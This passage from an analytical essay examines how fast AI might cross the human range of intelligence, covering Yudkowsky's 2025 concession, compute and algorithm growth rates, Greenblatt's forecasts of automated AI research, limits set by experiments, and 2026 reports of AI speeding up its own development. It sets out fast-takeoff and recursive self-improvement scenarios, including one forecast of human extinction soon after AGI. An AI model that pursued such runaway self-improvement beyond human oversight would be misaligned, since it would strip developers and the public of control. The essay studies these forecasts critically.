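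He guesses that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI improve only ten times faster. This alone would cut the fifty years to five, so he relies on each improvement speeding up the next to shorten it further.

The scenario also works only if the AI starts small. Five thousand times Anthropic's latest quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure is almost $50 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a quarter. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* anticipated the problem in 2014, arguing that if cheap hardware and the text of the internet are so useful to an AI, it would be surprising to find them still unused when AI reaches human level. Developers did use them before then, and language models were trained on much of the internet's text long before they could do research.

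If hardware can't grow that fast, better algorithms have to make up the difference. Algorithms currently improve by a factor of six a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. To cross the range in a week on fixed hardware, they would have to improve 130 to 270 times faster. Yudkowsky thought AIs doing research might be capable of something like this because a processor takes two billion steps a second and a neuron takes only about a hundred.

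The usual reply is that research involves more than thinking. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whom Grace cites, argues that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it absurd to expect AI research to go from clearly sub-human to obviously superhuman results in days or hours, because scientific and engineering projects don't work that quickly, though it allows that advanced AI might change this to some degree. For language models, the slow process is training. Testing a new method at full scale requires training a large model with it, which takes weeks or months however fast the researchers think. AI researchers could still gain a lot from small experiments and from choosing them better, so training time limits the speed-up but doesn't rule one out.

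Grace gives an example of how weak the feedback can be at first. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their total working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes strong only when the product does a large share of its makers' work.

She also used renewable energy to test whether a surge of effort speeds up a technology. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of progress she found hardly responded, and some were almost straight lines. This is one example, and it concerns money rather than thousands of tireless researchers. Brundage cites it as a reason for doubt in his review of Bostrom's book. He also quotes Hanson, who argued that intelligence consists of many good mental modules, with no one place to improve it.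 If Hanson is right, a single breakthrough is unlikely to multiply the growth rate by seventy.

### The exchange of 2025

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but added that his peers had once made a clear bet against him on this and lost. He also said that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

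He did not identify the bet. It may have been one that Yudkowsky won against Christiano about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A bet like that tests how soon AI reaches one level, so its result is little evidence of how long AI takes to get from that level to another.

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, posted about the exchange on the online forum LessWrong. He had long regarded the claim as the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI, and he complained that they had never publicly reckoned with it. He welcomed the concession and asked how it changed Yudkowsky's other views.

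Adam Scholl replied that he was confused, because he had understood the 2008 essay to mean that familiar differences in intelligence are a poor guide to how much intelligence is possible. He asked what recent evidence counted against that. Shlegeris conceded that he had been sloppy and said he agreed with the essay's actual point. He explained that he had taken Yudkowsky to be admitting a mistake about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next, and suggested that Yudkowsky might have misread himself in the same way.

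Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that there was nothing to take back. He confirmed that the concession was about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and said he had not thought either of them was discussing the space above Einstein.

This shows that Yudkowsky gave up the quick-crossing claim and kept the headroom claim. It doesn't show that the essay made the quick-crossing claim, and the essay gives no durations. Scholl was right about the text, and Shlegeris was right about what Yudkowsky had believed. Another participant was as puzzled as Scholl and said that nothing in the diagram bears on how long AI will take to equal Einstein.

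People who were there at the time remember claims that went beyond the diagram. A former MIRI employee had understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The same commenter said that many predictions made by people around MIRI in those years make sense only with that stronger claim. Someone else found the 2008 line about "weeks or hours" and concluded that a few years is far slower than Yudkowsky had meant. This second commenter thought that people who joined the conversation recently don't realize how fast the change was originally forecast to be.

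Other participants thought the concession was premature. One pointed out that the best language models could barely reason until late 2024, and that two of them had won Olympiad gold by the following summer. The participant suggested that the picture would have aged very well if AI reached Einstein's level within another couple of years. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's guidance, in November of the next year. This seems to support the picture as a claim about years, but not as a forecast of weeks.

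One commenter offered a more unusual defence, reading the essay as implying that the chips, energy and time that went into the best models of 2025 would be enough to train a superintelligence if people knew how. Kaplan's disclosure about the training compute of Claude models gives this some support, but it shows only that better methods can replace a good deal of compute. A superintelligence might still need much more than those models used.

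### Seven per cent of the journey

Seven per cent of 75 years is five and a quarter years. Yudkowsky didn't say which model he was counting from, but OpenAI published GPT-3 in the spring of 2020, five and a quarter years before the exchange. AI had not reached Einstein's level by 2025, so the figure describes an unfinished crossing. If the crossing ran from GPT-3 to the Riemann hypothesis, it took six and a half years, or about 8% of AI's history. If it started with GPT-4o, as Yudkowsky's other remark suggests, it took two and a half years, or 3%.

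His two defences don't fit together well. If AI reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, the crossing had lasted about a year when he conceded that he had underestimated how long it would take, so he had little to concede yet.

The percentage also depends on how long AI took to reach the bottom of the range. If researchers had needed another 75 years to get to the village idiot and AI had then advanced exactly as it did, the percentage would be 3.5% instead of 7%, although AI would be crossing the range no faster. Five and a quarter years would still be about 270 times as long as a week. One participant in the discussion said that even another ten years and two major breakthroughs would still look like a nearly vertical curve. That is true on a chart of AI's whole history, but people would still have those ten years to prepare.

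The share is better evidence for Bostrom's caption, which compares the time AI takes to reach the village idiot with the time it takes to get well past Einstein. By Yudkowsky's count, the first took about 70 years, so the caption would be wrong only if the second lasted until about 2090.

Training compute has grown much faster recently than it did for most of AI's history, so a recent year adds more orders of magnitude (OOMs) than an early one. We can correct for this by asking what share of all the OOMs gained in AI's history came in the same five years. Epoch AI's database lists the Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, at about 700,000 operations of training compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶.

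| Measure | Whole journey to 2025 | GPT-3 to 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 75 years | 5.25 years | 7% |
| Training compute since the Perceptron (1957) | 20.9 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs | 15% |
| Training compute since Theseus (1950) | 25.1 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs | 13% |

At the average pace since 1957, about 0.3 OOM a year, the last 3.2 OOMs would have taken around ten years instead of five, roughly doubling their share of the total time. So the crossing looks short in years partly because companies began to spend much more on training. Even so, about 85% of the growth in compute, measured in OOMs, came before GPT-3, which gives some support to the idea that the human range is a small part of the whole scale.

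Measuring progress by training compute makes the result depend on the first machine in the database. Theseus, Claude Shannon's maze-learning mechanical mouse, took only about 40 operations to train, and starting from it adds more than four orders of magnitude to the total. Training compute also misses progress made without training, including most of the progress in chess. It leaves out better algorithms too. Nobody has a good estimate of how much they contributed in the 1960s, so we can't calculate the share in effective compute.

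An order of magnitude (OOM) doesn't add the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. The 4.2 OOMs between Theseus and the Perceptron took AI from remembering a maze to telling simple patterns apart. By Greenblatt's overall figure, another 4.2 OOMs would take an AI from the median member of a profession to the best of two million.

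## Replies that the decisive crossing has not yet begun

Many people who expect a fast takeoff accept that language models took years to get from weak to outstanding human performance, but deny that this was the crossing that mattered. Some say language models are the wrong kind of AI for testing the argument, some that AI has yet to reach even the bottom of the human range, and others that the fast phase will start only when AI takes over AI research. Anyone can protect a forecast from contrary evidence by moving its starting point, so it's worth asking what observation would count against each reply.

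### Knowledge in place of intelligence

One participant in the 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's concession suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of knowledge can make up for modest intelligence. Language models have read far more than any person. They also know many ways of attacking a problem, which hides how limited they otherwise are. The participant thought that extra knowledge raises performance more slowly than extra intelligence would. If developers mainly add knowledge, AI would then move through the human range slowly, even if a tiny change in the brain separates an idiot from a genius.

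This fits Yudkowsky's line, which he meant in 2008 to represent whatever in a mind generates its accomplishments. A system that proved a theorem through insight would belong at a different point on that line from one that proved it because it had read ten thousand similar proofs.

The participant proposed measuring intelligence by how many examples a system needs to learn a concept or reach a given level at a task. AI does badly on this measure. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, whereas a person playing ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000.

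Another participant doubted that intelligence can be separated from knowledge in this way, citing evidence from people. In experiments, human infants stand out from chimpanzees more for how readily they copy others than for how well they solve new problems. Skill in one field seldom carries over to a distant one, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own subject. The first participant partly agreed and wondered whether intelligence might just be procedural knowledge of how to solve problems. If it is, language models have been gaining intelligence all along, and their slow improvement was a real crossing.

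Counting examples has its own problems, because some of the gap between AlphaGo Zero and a human player may come from the program's small network and a lack of effort to make it learn from fewer games. Developers of game-playing programs have had little reason to use fewer games, because a program can easily generate more by playing itself. These programs' networks are also roughly a hundredth the size of a language model, which is itself perhaps 10 to 100 times smaller than a human brain, and larger networks learn more from each example.

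Still, researchers could test this defence by teaching successive models an unfamiliar game and counting how many rounds each one needs to learn it. If models took years to get from a weak student's learning speed to a gifted student's, the crossing would be slow even by the defence's own measure.

The defence also protects less of the argument than it first appears to. Suppose developers build an AI with a language model's knowledge and a gifted person's ability to learn. In mathematics, where AI has already done what no mathematician managed alone, the new system would start above the human range, so although it might improve very quickly, it would not cross that range.

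### Learning from human text

More specifically, Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, attributes the slow climb to a shortage of good examples. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate human writing, which takes it from random parameters to something like human performance within months. Improving beyond that level is slower because developers can collect ordinary people's writing from the internet, but it is very hard to build a dataset that shows a model how to think like an exceptional person. Ruthenis concludes that weak and brilliant humans may be close together in ability, and that AI slows down between them because of how it learns. He thought that Yudkowsky held roughly the same view.

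Greenblatt answered that measured progress shows no such slowdown, since time horizons grew at least as fast after GPT-4 as they had while developers were rapidly scaling up pretraining. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. The capability scores that began to climb faster in 2024 also support his answer.

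Ruthenis replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a single training run takes a model from nothing to human level, but each advance beyond that needs people to discover something new. In the FOOM he has in mind, one training process would take an AI from random numbers through human level to superintelligence without people having to take over. A third participant suggested that the two men agreed about the growth rates and were judging suddenness over different spans of time.

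AlphaGo Zero shows that Ruthenis's kind of process is possible, since a single training run took it from random moves to playing better than the best human. But a Go program can generate unlimited practice, and every game ends with a clear result, whereas most work offers neither.

Developers now pay people to build substitutes. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that makes practice environments for AI. To teach a model to handle cross-border company buyouts, for example, a data company hires an expert to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI developers buy thousands of these environments. This looks like the slow manual progress that Ruthenis describes, and developers would hardly need so many environments if practice in one field made models good at all the others. However, AI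 agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) increasingly help to build them, so human labour may not limit the pace for much longer.

Ruthenis (2025) had made more detailed predictions in *A Bear Case*, a few months before the exchange. He expected that training by reward would not generalize far beyond fields where answers are easy to check, and that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can, would need a different approach, which he guessed was 5 to 15 years away. By default, he wrote, everyone would die less than a year after someone found it, so even this very pessimistic forecast allows for a takeoff of months.

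He made one exception. If AI "solved" mathematics, which he did not expect, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but its results in 2026, many of which took only a single prompt, go far beyond what he foresaw, so his prediction about discoveries was wrong for mathematics.

His main claim could survive this. A computer can check a proof, so he would expect training by reward to work best in mathematics. Fields with no quick check, such as choosing research directions or running a business, are a better test of his claim. If models in those fields improve steadily to the level of the best people and beyond, a shortage of brilliant examples was not holding them back.

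Someone asked what would change the forecast in *A Bear Case*, and a reader complained that the answer amounted to waiting until language models were already AGI. Another reader defended the choice of tests, arguing that researchers have often mistaken a task for proof of general intelligence, as Hofstadter did with chess, so a careful list will contain only tasks that come close to general intelligence itself. This reader accepted the drawback that nobody may be able to tell AGI is near until the last moment.

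### Whether AI can do a whole job

AI may not have entered the human range yet. Another participant in the 2025 discussion thought that in many professions AI was not as good as even the worst professionals when it had to work alone, reliably and over long periods, even if it was better at most of the separate tasks. If so, AI is still below the level of the village idiot, and nobody has seen it cross from there to Einstein.

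The best evidence on this from late 2026 concerns AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

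Agents needed more help with longer tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that even among successful tasks that took four to eight hours, people had to step in on more than half. OpenAI also excluded uncertain outcomes from its success rates, which makes the rates harder to interpret.

A weak professional from almost any field would fail most of these tasks too, since they come from one of the world's leading AI companies. Judged task by task, the agents are well inside the human range. But a job consists of many tasks that depend on one another. Suppose that a project has five steps, that an agent must complete all of them without help, and that its chance of success at each step is the same and independent of the others:

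| Success at each step | Success at all five steps |
|---|---|
| 23% (March 2026) | 0.06% |
| 46% (October 2026) | 2% |
| 92% (one more doubling) | 66% |

These figures only illustrate the effect, because real agents can notice a mistake and try again. They show how AI could improve steadily at tasks for years while remaining useless for whole projects, then become good at projects within months. This makes a late and quick crossing plausible for whole jobs.

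The speed would have little to do with Yudkowsky's reasoning, though. AI would cross quickly because it was already excellent at most parts of the job before it overcame its last weaknesses, not because human brains are similar to one another. People would also have had years of warning while AI mastered those parts.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) compares well-known forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's internal results, and finds that AI is much further from doing whole jobs than the forecasts imply. He looks at the length of the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 times the length that OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times the length that Google measured. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, the ratios are 111 and 114. A factor of 33 is about five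 doublings, so if the length of real tasks doubled every six months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about two and a half years.

These figures support the idea that AI has yet to enter the range for long projects, but they don't suggest that it will cross quickly once it does. Naam also found that task length inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts.

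The crossing may already have begun in some professions. The participant who raised the objection thought AI was probably already better than the least capable therapists and tutors, whose work can be done remotely and doesn't involve long projects. If AI entered the human range in those professions by 2025, each further year in which the best tutors remain better than AI is evidence against a quick crossing. The same test will apply to engineers and managers once an AI can do such a job unsupervised for months as well as the weakest person employed to do it.

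### When AI does the AI research

The most important reply is that people did most of the work that took language models through the human range, so progress went at the pace of human research. On this view, the fast phase begins at something like Bostrom's crossover, when AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do.

Greenblatt has estimated how fast AI would progress once AI research is fully automated, which he defines as the point when a company could remove all but five or ten of the people working on it and progress would slow by less than 5%. In the essay for Redwood Research that also contains his estimates of ability per OOM, his median guess is that effective compute would grow by about six OOMs in the first year after that point, if the company went as fast as it could. All of this growth would come from better software, and he equates it with about five years of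 progress at the earlier pace.

At an even pace, six OOMs a year would take AI across two to four OOMs in four to eight months:

| Growth of effective compute | OOMs per year | Time to cross 2 OOMs | Time to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rate | 1.48 | 16 months | 32 months |
| Twice the recent rate | 2.96 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Greenblatt's median after full automation | 6 | 4 months | 8 months |
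| Rate needed for a crossing in one week | 104 to 208 | 1 week | 1 week |

Davidson similarly estimated that AI would take less than a year to get from AGI to superintelligence. Both forecast crossings are much faster than those seen so far, but would still take months. A crossing in a week would require effective compute to grow 17 to 35 times faster than in Greenblatt's median forecast.

In Greenblatt's scenario, too, the AIs spend most of the year above Einstein's level. At the start, he imagines the company running 20,000 copies of an AI, each working at 50 times human speed and about as capable as the tenth-best human AI researcher. He places these copies 0.5 SD below the best humans in AI research and 1 SD below them in other fields. At his usual rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, they would reach the top of the human range in under a month in AI research and within about seven weeks elsewhere.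 They would spend the other ten months or more moving beyond it and end the year about 6 SDs above the best humans, a larger gap than the one between the median member of a profession and its best.

However, AI might begin to speed up research well before fully automating it, and this feedback would shorten the crossing. In one of Greenblatt's examples, AI matches the median employee of an AI company in 2027 and fully automates the research at the start of 2028. In between, AI triples the speed of progress, so the upper part of the human range takes one year to cross instead of three.

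### Experiments and computing power

Sceptics answer that even tireless AI researchers would have to wait for experiments and training runs. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months and the final training run takes six weeks. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the developer could produce models only about four times as fast.

By Amdahl's law, the greatest possible speed-up is one divided by the share of time that cannot be shortened. If waiting for experiments and training takes up a quarter of the time, the limit is a factor of four. That would just about allow Greenblatt's six OOMs a year, which needs a factor of 4.1 (6 ÷ 1.48). A crossing in a week needs a factor of 70 to 140, so waiting could take up no more than about 1% of the present time.

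Computing power limits the feedback in a second way, because agents compete with experiments for chips. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. A company that assigned a million agents to research would have to take computing power from other uses, such as experiments.

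People who expect a fast takeoff reply that the waiting time isn't fixed. Greenblatt observes that the best research scientists at an AI company seem to get far more out of the same computing power than the median scientist. An AI better than any of them might need fewer or smaller experiments. He expects this advantage to continue at first beyond the human range, but thinks it could plausibly fade soon afterwards. He also expects developers to shorten their training runs during the year, which would push them towards smaller, faster models.

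His forecast already assumes that something holds research back. Twenty thousand copies at 50 times human speed do the work of a million researchers, far more than any AI company employs, yet he expects them to make progress only about five times as fast. Someone who thinks that experiments matter even more could lower that speedup to two or three times. One would have to assume that experiments hardly matter to get a crossing of days.

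In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI tools are making very hard engineering problems manageable and expects at least a year of rapid progress to follow, but he denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

By late 2026 the companies had begun to measure the feedback, and their results disagree. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thought the acceleration was dangerous enough that he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

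OpenAI's research output is about four times what it would be without agents, but that doesn't mean its research is progressing four times as fast, because agents also run experiments that no person would have thought worth the time. The Rundown AI notes that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but that OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

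Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, looks at the whole research process and concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. Amdahl's law would predict this result if agents speed up some steps but not others, and OpenAI's results for monitoring and inference code show how much the speedup can vary between steps.

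A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, appeared to contradict the report. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker process than the one in Yudkowsky's essays, where the AI rewrites itself. Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October finding can both be true if AI has taken over work that would otherwise have required more staff. Something may also have changed in the intervening weeks. The October finding is better evidence because it came from an assessment of research speed, whereas an executive explaining recent successes has reason to present them favorably.

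The clearest sign of feedback comes from Anthropic. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, assessed the company's research in November. According to invertedpassion's summary, METR found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025 and attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the important figures. The company was also preparing to go public, which gave it a motive to appear to be accelerating.

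If doubling the rate of progress means that effective compute grows twice as fast, crossing two to four OOMs would take 8 to 16 months. One more doubling would bring growth to about the six OOMs a year that Greenblatt expects after full automation. Crossing in a week would require six or seven doublings from the recent rate, and Anthropic has had one of them.

Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, thinks that people inside the leading companies are inclined to overreact to such results. He describes a workforce that was already anxious about AI and now watches thousands of agents do productive work every day. He may be right about the mood, but this does not affect whether METR measured the doubling correctly.

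Future measurements could count against either side. If agents take over most research tasks at several companies and effective compute still grows by only one or two orders of magnitude a year, the feedback is too weak to support a fast takeoff. If the rate at Anthropic doubles again, and each doubling takes less time than the one before, experiments limit progress less than the sceptics suppose.
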